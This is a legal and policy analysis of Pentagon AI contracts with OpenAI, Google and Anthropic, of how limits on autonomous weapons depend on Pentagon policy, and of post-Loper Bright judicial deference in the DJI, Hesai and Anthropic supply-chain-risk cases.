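OpenAI relies on more than the clause. It runs the model only in the cloud, with its own safety filters (its "safety stack") and cleared engineers, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its data link, but software in a data center could pick targets and send drones to them while the link is up. OpenAI's filters might catch that. Contract papers that The Intercept obtained include a section on "System Oversight", dated February 27, which the government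 blacked out completely. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section.

Google's agreement, which it confirmed in April, permits "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes the agreement's weapons clause, which says the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons "(including target selection)" without appropriate human oversight and control. The mention of target selection goes further than the Pentagon's definition, because it could cover software that selects a target for someone else to attack. But the clause says "should not", which is weaker than "will not". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.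 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by May 1 eight companies had agreed to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

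### When the Pentagon rewrites the directive

If a contract bases its limits on Pentagon policy, the Pentagon may be able to change those limits by changing the policy. OpenAI says its contract guards against this by referring to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that use of its models must meet the current standards even if the policies change.

The published clause supports that only in part. It cites Directive 3000.09 "(dtd 25 January 2023)", the effective date of the current public version, but in a sentence that requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo rigorous testing before deployment. The sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. Unless an unpublished term fixes the version, that phrase most naturally means whatever policy is in force when the clause is applied.

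If a new directive dropped the requirement to test weapons in realistic conditions, OpenAI could still insist on the 2023 testing standard for its own model, because the contract fixes that version. But if the Pentagon had a rule requiring human control over attacks on people and later repealed it, OpenAI's weapons limit would cover those attacks only while the rule was in force, even though nobody had amended the contract.

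The definition can also change. The clause doesn't define "autonomous weapons", so the Pentagon would presumably use the definition in its own glossary. If it revised the glossary to classify radar-hunting drones as semi-autonomous, the limit would no longer cover them.

| Limit | Source of its meaning | Effect of a new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no "fully autonomous weapons" | The company's own words | None |
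| OpenAI: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where human control is required | Law and Pentagon policy, undated in the published clause | Probably moves with the policy |
| OpenAI: testing before deployment | The 2023 directive, by date | None on paper |
| Google: no autonomous weapons without "appropriate" oversight | A word the published clause doesn't define | None directly, but the Pentagon could read "appropriate" in light of its new policy |

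Nobody outside has seen this happen yet, because the update that the President ordered has not appeared in public.

Even a dated reference protects a company only if the company can enforce it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes that the government is the first and often the only party to interpret the terms when it uses the system. A contractor under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. The AI agreements are reportedly "other transactions", a flexible kind of deal that the usual disputes process doesn't cover, so a company has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement, but the use it objected to would already have happened by then. The public also can't judge how OpenAI's freeze works without the full agreement.

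### Ending contracts with companies that set limits

The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, made the Pentagon's stance on suppliers a general policy for national security agencies. It requires the agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

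An agency can do this "for default", which blames the company for failing to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The rule also applies to subcontractors, so a company in Anthropic's position could have its model removed from another firm's product, such as Maven, which included Claude. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to one year for reasons including operational needs, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

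In its client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring took this to mean ending contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is narrower. A company that declines a clause once, before signing, has not done so "repeatedly", and there is no contract to end. The rule applies more clearly to a company that keeps blocking uses after the military has come to rely on it. That could be a problem for OpenAI, whose main protection is a set of filters that can refuse requests. The filters may comply with the rule if officials have approved them, but then the company's limit depends on the officials' continued approval.

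### Who should decide?

Anthropic argues that a supplier may decide what it sells. Amodei conceded in writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that the department was entitled to choose other contractors. In Anthropic's view, declining to sell Claude for a job it does badly is no different from an engine maker refusing to certify its engine for a heavier aircraft.

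The Pentagon's best reply is that this kind of supplier can gain a veto over how the military uses its model. The military can't easily replace a model that is already inside its targeting software, and in October, Toh and Mullins found it still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate substitute for Claude. If a supplier could forbid a use in the middle of a war, it would be making a decision for which voters can't hold it responsible. Some critics of the Pentagon's contracts have a similar worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies were gaining power over wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations". An argument published in Lawfare raises the same problem with the question of whether a future president should be able to drop xAI if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

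Anthropic can answer that it stated its limits in advance and offered to help with a transition, so nobody faced a sudden shutdown. It can also say that the government's order for every agency to stop using Claude went well beyond choosing another supplier. The Pentagon could respond that ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products. That justifies telling those contractors to replace Claude in military systems, but it is a weaker reason to stop a civilian agency from using it.

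The argument about elected officials also has a gap. "Any lawful use" leaves the decision to the executive branch's own reading of the law. Congress has not set a limit, and an appointed official can rewrite the directive that applies. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks Congress should set the limit (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Tillipman also wants answers from Congress and the courts.

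The stronger objection to definition by contract is that a company's limit binds only the parties that signed it, and a customer that dislikes it can go elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in March that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

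## What did the Supreme Court change about agency definitions in 2024?

Until June 28, 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear word in a statute. They now have to decide for themselves what the word means. Courts still trust agencies more on questions of fact and on terms that Congress has expressly told agencies to define. In recent lawsuits over two Pentagon blacklists, judges have often accepted the Pentagon's view of the facts, but have generally interpreted the disputed words themselves or avoided deciding their meaning.

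### The old rule: Chevron

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution in areas with dirty air. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could replace a boiler without a permit if the factory's total emissions did not rise much. Environmental groups thought each large piece of equipment should count. The Court upheld the agency's definition, using a test with two steps:

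1. The court asks whether Congress has directly addressed the question. If it has, the court enforces Congress's answer.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court asks only whether the agency's answer rests on "a permissible construction of the statute", a phrase quoted by the Cato Institute. If it does, the court must accept it.

Lawyers call this acceptance "deference." *After Chevron* (2024), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that it mattered only when a court disagreed with an agency's reading but found it reasonable. Deference also allowed agencies to change their interpretations. The EPA had adopted its factory-wide definition in 1981, after a change of president, and the Court did not count the change against the agency.

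### What Loper Bright put in its place

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a federal statute that lets the government put observers on fishing boats to collect data. The National Marine Fisheries Service read the statute as also allowing it to make herring companies pay for the observers. Two appeals courts upheld the requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and sent the cases back.

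Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which instructs a court reviewing an agency's action to "decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts reasoned that a court does not decide a question if it must accept the agency's answer. *Chevron* had presumed that Congress leaves a gap in a statute because it wants the agency to fill it. Roberts thought this presumption was a fiction, since many gaps are oversights. In his view, even a very unclear statute has "a single, best meaning" that judges must find.

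Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, argued that some unclear words raise questions that legal training cannot answer. One of her examples was a law that regulates a "protein", which raises the question of how long a chain of amino acids must be to count as one. She thought Congress would want the Food and Drug Administration to decide. Roberts answered that judges handle technical statutes all the time and can learn from the agency's explanation without having to adopt it.

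Suppose a statute required a report on any missile that "selects" its own target, and the Pentagon decided that a missile does not select when it chooses one ship from a flotilla. Under *Chevron*, a judge who disagreed but found the Pentagon's reading reasonable would have had to accept it. Under *Loper Bright*, the same judge would apply their own reading, assuming someone could bring the case.

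The Court left in place its earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes the change as a move by courts from required deference to independent judgment about what federal statutes mean.

### What agencies still have

#### The power to persuade

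An agency's reading of a law can still influence a judge. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime for nights they spent on call to answer fire alarms. A Labor Department official had published views on how to count such time. The Supreme Court held that these views did not bind judges but deserved weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent they were, qualities that can give an agency's reading "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

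Roberts endorsed this approach in *Loper Bright*. He added that an agency's reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. If an agency rewrites its definition after each election, the definition therefore carries less weight under *Skidmore* than it did under *Chevron*.

#### Express delegation

Congress can also let an agency write the definition. One of Roberts's examples was a law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that term in its regulations. Under such a law, the court decides how much authority Congress gave the agency, then checks that the agency stayed within it and reasoned sensibly. It does not decide whether the agency chose the best definition.

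A few words in a bill can therefore change who defines the term. If Congress regulated "autonomous weapon systems" without defining them or saying who should, a court would decide what the term covers. If Congress added "as defined by the Secretary of Defense", the Secretary would define it, and the court would mostly check that the definition stayed within the limits of the law. For example, the court could reject a definition that no autonomous weapon met, because Congress presumably meant the law to cover some weapons.

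The Court did not require Congress to use particular words to delegate discretion to an agency. Roberts wrote that terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can also leave an agency room to choose. Agencies now have a reason to argue that an unclear statute grants them discretion, and a judge who agrees may reach a result close to the one *Chevron* would have produced. But the judge must first find that grant in the statute, whereas *Chevron* presumed it from the ambiguity.

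#### An agency's own rules

*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) concerns a different text, a regulation that the agency itself wrote. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, had a dispute over benefits that turned on the word "relevant" in a rule of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Since 1945 courts had accepted an agency's reading of its own rule unless it was plainly wrong. The Supreme Court kept that doctrine by a single vote, but a court may now defer only if:

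- the rule is still genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation;
- the agency's reading is reasonable;
- the reading is the agency's official position and draws on its expertise;
- the agency reached it by fair and considered judgment, and did not adopt it for the lawsuit or spring it on people who had relied on another reading.

*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, but the two are hard to reconcile. If judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, it is not obvious why they should ever defer to an agency's reading of its own rule. The usual defense is that the agency wrote the rule and knows what it intended, but deference also gives the agency a reason to write vaguely and settle the meaning later. Whether either decision applies to an internal order like the Pentagon's autonomy directive is a separate question.

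### The list of "Chinese military companies"

Two Chinese manufacturers have tested the Pentagon's reading of a defense statute since *Loper Bright*. Section 1260H of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A listed company cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security and loses access to some Energy Department money. The drone maker DJI and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, both sued.

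The statute covers any "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". It defines the first part of that phrase, "military-civil fusion contributor", with a list of criteria, such as knowingly receiving Chinese government help through science programs that the military planning apparatus started. It is unresolved whether a company only has to meet one of the criteria or must also actually contribute to China's defense industry. Requiring both would make it harder for the Pentagon to list a company that sells mostly to hobbyists or carmakers.

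According to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025), a district judge in Washington defined the statutory phrase before examining the evidence against Hesai. The judge rejected the argument that the statute has no separate contribution requirement, but found that Hesai met the requirement. Two months later, the same judge applied the court's definition of "contribute" to DJI and upheld that listing too. The Pentagon therefore won both cases on the facts, under the judge's own definition.

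Both companies appealed, and the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled on DJI first. Both sides agreed that contribution is a separate requirement, so Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, assumed that it was without deciding the question.

The court did defer to the Pentagon on the facts. The Pentagon relied on a news article reporting that China had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that carries tax breaks and cash subsidies. DJI objected that the article showed only that it was eligible for the benefits. The court thought it reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving them, and gave the Pentagon's inference "substantial deference".

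But the Pentagon had blacked out all but the heading of its explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The district judge had filled the gap with arguments from the Pentagon's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. The appeals court held that this broke an old rule that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. It sent that part of the case back so the district court could examine the classified explanation.

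Four days later, Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, ruled for Hesai on other grounds, holding that the Pentagon had denied the company due process by listing it without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it reply. The court did not decide whether the Pentagon had misread section 1260H. Foretek (2026) reported in *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties* that the judges had raised serious questions about the department's broad interpretation at the March hearing. Hesai's listing stayed in force while the Pentagon corrected its procedure.

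Congress, meanwhile, had amended the definition to add companies "affiliated with" China's armed forces and companies that the Chinese government names a "Single Champion". The amendments took effect in December 2024, and the Pentagon used the new criteria when it listed DJI again in June 2026. Congress can change a definition in this way after a court rejects an agency's reading of it, but the agency can't do so itself.

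### "Supply chain risk" and Anthropic

After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on Claude, the Pentagon used two statutes against the company. The statutes define "supply chain risk" in different words, so the two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges were interpreting different texts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin considered a statute that applies only to the Pentagon and defines the term as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a protected system, for instance by maliciously adding an unwanted function. A Pentagon memo argued that Anthropic's contract terms met this definition because they gave the company an "operational veto" over military operations.

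Judge Lin rejected that reading in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She read the text as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and a company that openly refuses a contract term is doing neither. A 2010 Senate report supported her reading because it described the danger as counterfeit parts and malicious code. She also thought the statute would have no real limits if the definition covered any supplier the Secretary found too difficult to trust.

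The Pentagon argued that predicting supply chain risk fell within its special expertise, so the court should give it the most deference. Lin replied that the designation failed "even according maximum deference", because nothing in the record gave a reason to expect sabotage. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and set the designation aside.

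The challenge under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the appeals court in Washington. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the Pentagon told that court Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic, because the two designations were "distinct agency actions". The 2018 act covers a risk from "any person", while the other statute requires "an adversary", so a judge could consistently find that Anthropic met one definition and not the other.

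On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the statute covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she disagreed with the majority about the act's definition of the term.

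According to Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, so it does not seem to have simply adopted the Pentagon's definition. Frazier thinks Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. *Loper Bright* changed who decides what a statute means, but agencies can still win. If Frazier's description is right, this case shows that a court using its independent judgment can reach a definition as broad as the agency wanted.

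| Ruling | Disputed words | Who won | Meaning of the words | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesai, district court, 2025 | "Military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" | Pentagon | The judge defined them | The judge accepted the Pentagon's evidence |
| DJI, district court, 2025 | The same phrase, especially "contributor" | Pentagon | The judge defined them | The judge accepted the evidence, partly for reasons the Pentagon had not given |
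| DJI, appeals court, 2026 | "Contributor" | Each side in part | Assumed, not decided | Deference on government assistance; contribution sent back |
| Hesai, appeals court, 2026 | The same phrase | Hesai, on due process | Not decided | Not decided |
| Anthropic, California, 2026 | "Supply chain risk" in the Pentagon's own statute | Anthropic | No deference: the judge read the text | No reason to expect sabotage |
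| Anthropic, appeals court, 2026 | "Supply chain risk" in the 2018 act | Pentagon | Apparently the court's own reading | "Ample support" for the Pentagon |

### Does deference on national security survive?

Scholars disagreed about this long before *Loper Bright*. In *Chevronizing Foreign Relations Law* (2007), Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued that courts should defer to the executive branch when a foreign relations statute is unclear, because interpreting it requires policy judgments that judges are badly placed to make. Derek Jinks and Neal Katyal replied the same year, in *Disregarding Foreign Relations Law*, that courts should not defer on laws meant to constrain the executive, because the executive could then choose what the constraint meant.

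*Loper Bright* removed the doctrine that Posner and Sunstein had built on and made no exception for national security. The instruction that courts "decide all relevant questions of law" has no separate version for defense statutes. This is a strong argument that special deference on the meaning of words is gone.

The counterargument is that judges' caution about military matters never depended on *Chevron*. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a dispute about a security clearance, the Supreme Court described a traditional reluctance to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs unless Congress has provided otherwise. The Court based this on the President's constitutional role and on the limits of what outsiders can judge, and overruling *Chevron* changed neither reason.

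The Washington appeals court showed that caution in April 2026, when it refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case went on. According to the Clearinghouse, the judges weighed the company's likely financial losses against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. But the order concerned the harm a temporary block might do, so it is poor evidence that the court would accept the Pentagon's definition of a word.

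*Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that nearly 150 former judges told the same court it should not defer simply because the executive invokes national security. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he agrees with Lin that the phrase "national security" cannot end judicial review. He argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer and Lin disagree mostly about how far to trust the Pentagon's assessment of a danger, a question *Loper Bright* did not address.

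The DJI ruling suggests that even deference on facts may not be special to defense. The law firm White & Case had warned companies of the "strong deference" courts give to national security findings. But the appeals court cited cases about labor disputes and disability benefits for its standard. In those cases, too, judges uphold an agency's finding if a reasonable person could accept the evidence. The court also held the Pentagon to the ordinary rule that an agency's decision can be upheld only for the reasons the agency gave.

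The hardest words are those that mix a definition with a prediction, as "risk" does. After *Loper Bright*, judges decide whether an open refusal to accept a contract term can count as sabotage, because that is a question about meaning. The Pentagon can still expect them to respect its forecast of whether a particular company might turn to sabotage, so an agency that wants deference will describe its position as a forecast. Lin treated the two questions separately and required some evidence for the forecast. The other rulings in the table do not settle how much evidence is enough when the government has a plausible military worry but little to support it.

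On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of mid-November, the case was still open.

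## Would a court review the Pentagon's definition?

A court probably would not review the definition currently, because it is part of an internal order and nobody loses a legal right when a service calls a missile semi-autonomous. A court would be more likely to hear a case if Congress wrote its own rule on autonomous weapons and attached a consequence to it. The Pentagon's control over the definition would then depend on the wording of the statute.

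### No statute to interpret

*Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, concerns how judges read statutes, and the Department of Defense was not interpreting a statute when it wrote its 2023 directive. The glossary defines its terms "for the purpose of this directive", and the reference list names other directives, instructions, memoranda and a technical standard, but no act of Congress. A campaign group that challenged the definition in court as too narrow would have no obvious law to cite.

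*Kisor*, the 2019 decision on agencies' readings of their own regulations, fits a little better, because the Pentagon did write the directive. But a directive creates policy and assigns duties inside the department, as the Georgetown law professor Donohue (2026) explains in *The National Security Administrative State*. Courts sometimes hold an agency to its internal rules, mostly when the rules protect particular people who deal with the agency. The senior review protects the public in general, so it is hard for any one person to get a court to require it.

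Congress uses a similar term in one law, which requires yearly reports on "lethal autonomous weapon systems". A judge could in principle decide what those words mean, but the Pentagon's directive largely determines which weapons the reports cover.

### Barriers to a lawsuit

#### Military functions

Because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts military functions from its rulemaking procedure, a group couldn't force the Pentagon to take public comments on a new definition. The exemption covers only that procedure and doesn't bar lawsuits.

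Courts also read the exemption narrowly. In 1995 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to contract guards at a nuclear weapons site, reasoning that it might then cover even window washers. Another appeals court applied it in 2003 to a safety zone beside a Navy bombing range. Deciding which weapons need senior approval is much closer to the core of the exemption than the guards' work was.

The act has a separate exclusion that does prevent lawsuits under it, for military authority exercised "in the field in time of war". The exclusion covers a brigade commander's decision to launch a drone swarm in battle, but probably not a definition that an official signs in Washington, since judges have mostly confined it to decisions tied to active operations.

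If a President personally wrote the definition, nobody could challenge it as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the act doesn't cover the President. Courts could still hear a constitutional claim. The June 2026 memorandum told the Pentagon to write the update, so the update would be the Pentagon's own action and would not have this protection.

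#### Agency discretion

The same act excludes from review decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. Judges apply this exclusion when they have no standard to measure a decision against. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a statute let the CIA director dismiss employees whenever he should "deem" it necessary or advisable. The Supreme Court held that a dismissed employee couldn't challenge the decision under the act but could still bring constitutional claims.

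The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is about as open-ended as the CIA statute. Its glossary is more specific, so a judge could compare a missile's behavior with the phrase "individual targets or specific target groups". This barrier to review therefore protects the senior officials' decision to approve a weapon better than it protects a service's decision to call one semi-autonomous.

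#### Standing

Under Article III of the Constitution, federal courts decide only actual cases. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Worry about AI-guided missiles alone doesn't meet the test. This requirement is the hardest barrier for most people who want a broader definition.

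#### Political questions

Judges leave some questions to the elected branches under a doctrine drawn from the Constitution's separation of powers. After National Guard troops shot students at Kent State University, students asked the courts to supervise the Guard's training. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), the Supreme Court refused and described the training and equipping of troops as professional military judgments. A court would probably also refuse a request to rewrite the directive.

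The political question doctrine is much weaker once Congress has legislated. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), the Supreme Court held that judges can't avoid interpreting a statute merely because the result has political overtones.

#### Secrecy

To prove that a missile selects its own targets, a plaintiff would need to know how its software works, which the Pentagon and the manufacturer keep secret. The government can withhold evidence in a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security, under a privilege the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

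Congress can reduce this problem. When it amended the law on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies in 2024, it let the government show classified evidence to the judge alone. In the DJI case, Judge Garcia left the district court to decide whether the company or its lawyers should also get some access to that evidence.

#### Arms exports

Congress wrote only one of these barriers specifically for weapons, in the Arms Export Control Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports*, the President designates which items count as defense articles, and subsection (h) bars courts from reviewing those designations. The government relied on this bar in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), after officials put a computer diskette under export controls but not a book containing the same encryption code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the exporter's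 Administrative Procedure Act claim, but it considered and rejected the constitutional claims.

If the State Department added "autonomous weapons" to the export list, a manufacturer could do little to contest the entry in court. The bar on judicial review doesn't cover the Pentagon's directive, a report to Congress or a purchase by the Army.

### One missile, four statutes

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring the Pentagon to report each year on "every autonomous weapon system" in service. The Pentagon leaves out an anti-ship missile. Crews fire the missile at a flotilla they have located, and its software chooses which ship to hit. The Pentagon calls the missile semi-autonomous because a particular flotilla counts as a specific target group.

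A year later the Pentagon edits its glossary so that a type of target also counts as a "specific target group." Its definition of an autonomous weapon then excludes a drone that hunts for any enemy radar in an area.

Assume for now that a court agrees to hear a challenge to both omissions. The answer depends on how Congress defined the term.

| Definition in the statute | Who decides what it means | Room left to the Pentagon | Effect of editing the directive | Difference made by the 2024 ruling |
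|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A court | It can try to persuade the judge | Little | Large |
| "As defined by the Secretary" | The Secretary of Defense | Wide, if it gives reasons | Immediate | Small |
| The 2023 directive's definitions, fixed by date | A court, reading the Pentagon's old text | Mostly the facts | None | Only where the text is unclear |
| A full definition | Congress, and a court where the text is unclear | Mostly the facts | None | Only where the text is unclear |

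#### The term undefined

A judge would ask what "autonomous weapon system" meant when Congress passed the law, and the Pentagon's glossary would be an obvious place to look. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the judge who first heard Hesai's challenge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, used the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms to define "defense industrial base" because Congress had not defined it. Hesai had suggested the dictionary, and the Pentagon offered no rival definition.

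Using an agency's dictionary is not the same as deferring to the agency, and the same judge rejected the Pentagon's reading of the statutory phrase that contains the term. (The appeals court later reversed the judgment on other grounds.)

The Pentagon would probably succeed in defending its classification of the missile. It has classed homing missiles as semi-autonomous since 2012, and that consistency would count in its favor. A judge could still conclude that software which picks one ship out of five "selects" a target.

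The Pentagon would probably lose a case over the drone because its new glossary contradicts what it published earlier. Before 2024, a reasonable reading alone might have been enough for it to win.

#### "As defined by the Secretary"

Congress expressly delegated the definition to the Pentagon, so a court would probably uphold both omissions. The Pentagon would need a reason for treating "any radar in this area" as a target somebody had selected, but it would not have to convince the judge that its definition was the best one.

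Congress could grant even more discretion by covering weapons that the Secretary "deems" autonomous. The government would then cite *Webster* and argue that the judge had nothing to review. Even a detailed definition can give the Secretary broad discretion. In the version of the Chinese companies law that the Hesai judge applied, a list of specific criteria ended with "any other entities the Secretary determines is appropriate".

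#### The 2023 definitions, fixed by date

If Congress instead adopted the definitions in the directive "as in effect on January 25, 2023", the Pentagon's later edit would not affect the report, and the radar-hunting drone would have to appear in it. The Pentagon could still use its new glossary for senior review, but it would then have two definitions in use.

The missile would probably remain outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because of the glossary's allowance for homing missiles. The dispute would then be about evidence on the crews' procedures, such as how old their information on the flotilla's position usually is when they fire.

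Congress would have to adopt the whole glossary. If it adopted only the sentence that defines an autonomous weapon, the judge would again have to work out what "select" and "specific target group" mean.

If a statute cited the autonomy directive by date but added "or successor directive," every new version of the directive could change the statute's meaning. The U.S. Senate bill by Coons and Reed uses that phrase for the Pentagon's policies on purchasing and the law of war. If Congress named only the directive, with no date, a judge would probably apply the version in force when Congress passed the statute. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a reference to a specific law usually means that law as it stood when Congress referred to it.

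#### A full definition

If Congress writes the whole definition itself, its choice of verbs may decide whether the missile is covered. The phrase "identify, select, or engage" in Schiff's bill would cover it, whereas a copy of the Pentagon's 2023 glossary would probably leave it out. In either case, the Pentagon could not change the definition in the law by editing its directive.

If Congress copied the word "intended" from the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon into a statute, the Pentagon could still keep considerable control, because the military service's own documents would be the main evidence of what it intended. A definition based on what a weapon can do would give a judge test results to examine.

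### Who could bring the case

A court would probably not hear a challenge to either omission if the law required only a report to Congress. The leading decision is *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Hodel* (Ginsburg, Starr and Sentelle, 1988). Congress had required the Secretary of the Interior to explain "in detail" why he rejected proposals about oil drilling off California, and the state complained that his explanations were not detailed enough. The judges held that Congress, rather than a court, should decide whether the report was satisfactory. They did order him to redo part of an environmental study, which a different law required him to prepare for the public as well as for Congress.

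Guam, Hawaii and the Northern Mariana Islands lost for similar reasons in *Guerrero v. Clinton* (Rymer, 1998). They wanted fuller reports on what migration from two Pacific island nations cost them, and a lower court had ordered the government to disclose its data and methods. The appeals court reversed the order because the report had no legal effect. Congress had "no obligation to consider" it, and a better report could not force Congress to pay them anything.

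Neither decision involved an official who refused to report. A plaintiff would have a somewhat better argument if the Pentagon sent no report at all, but would still have to show an injury.

Courts can review a report to Congress when it has legal consequences. The list of Chinese military companies is also a yearly report to Congress, but courts review it because a listed company loses access to federal contracts. The likely plaintiffs therefore depend on what consequences the law attaches to the report.

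A contractor would have the best chance of getting a court to review the definition if the law barred or delayed purchases of autonomous weapons. Hesai argued that its listing automatically excluded it from government contracts, and Judge Garcia held that it did not have to name a particular contract it wanted. He also rejected the argument that national security in general excused the lack of notice. DJI relied instead on lost business, and its due process claim failed because it was still the market leader.

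But a contractor would sue to have its drone excluded from the definition, not to have a missile added, so the companies most able to get a court to hear them would mostly be asking for a narrower definition.

A manufacturer might complain that the Pentagon had listed its missile but not a competitor's similar one. DJI made a similar argument by pointing to Volkswagen and Nissan, and the court said the Pentagon need not investigate every comparable company before listing one. The manufacturer would have a stronger case if the Pentagon had already examined the competitor's missile and classified it differently.

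**A losing bidder** could argue that the winning weapon had not undergone a review required by statute. Courts hear challenges to military purchases, though Donohue notes that they defer heavily to the agency and rarely find that it acted arbitrarily. In 2018, however, a federal appeals court ruled for the software company Palantir because the Army had not properly checked, as a statute required, whether commercial products could meet its needs. A bidder who could cite only the directive would have a much weaker case, since the directive is not a procurement law.

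Members of Congress would probably fail if they sued as individuals. The Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that six members who had voted against a law could not challenge it on the sole ground that it weakened Congress. A committee that its chamber has authorized to sue has a better chance, but the process is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Donald McGahn in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021, after a settlement.

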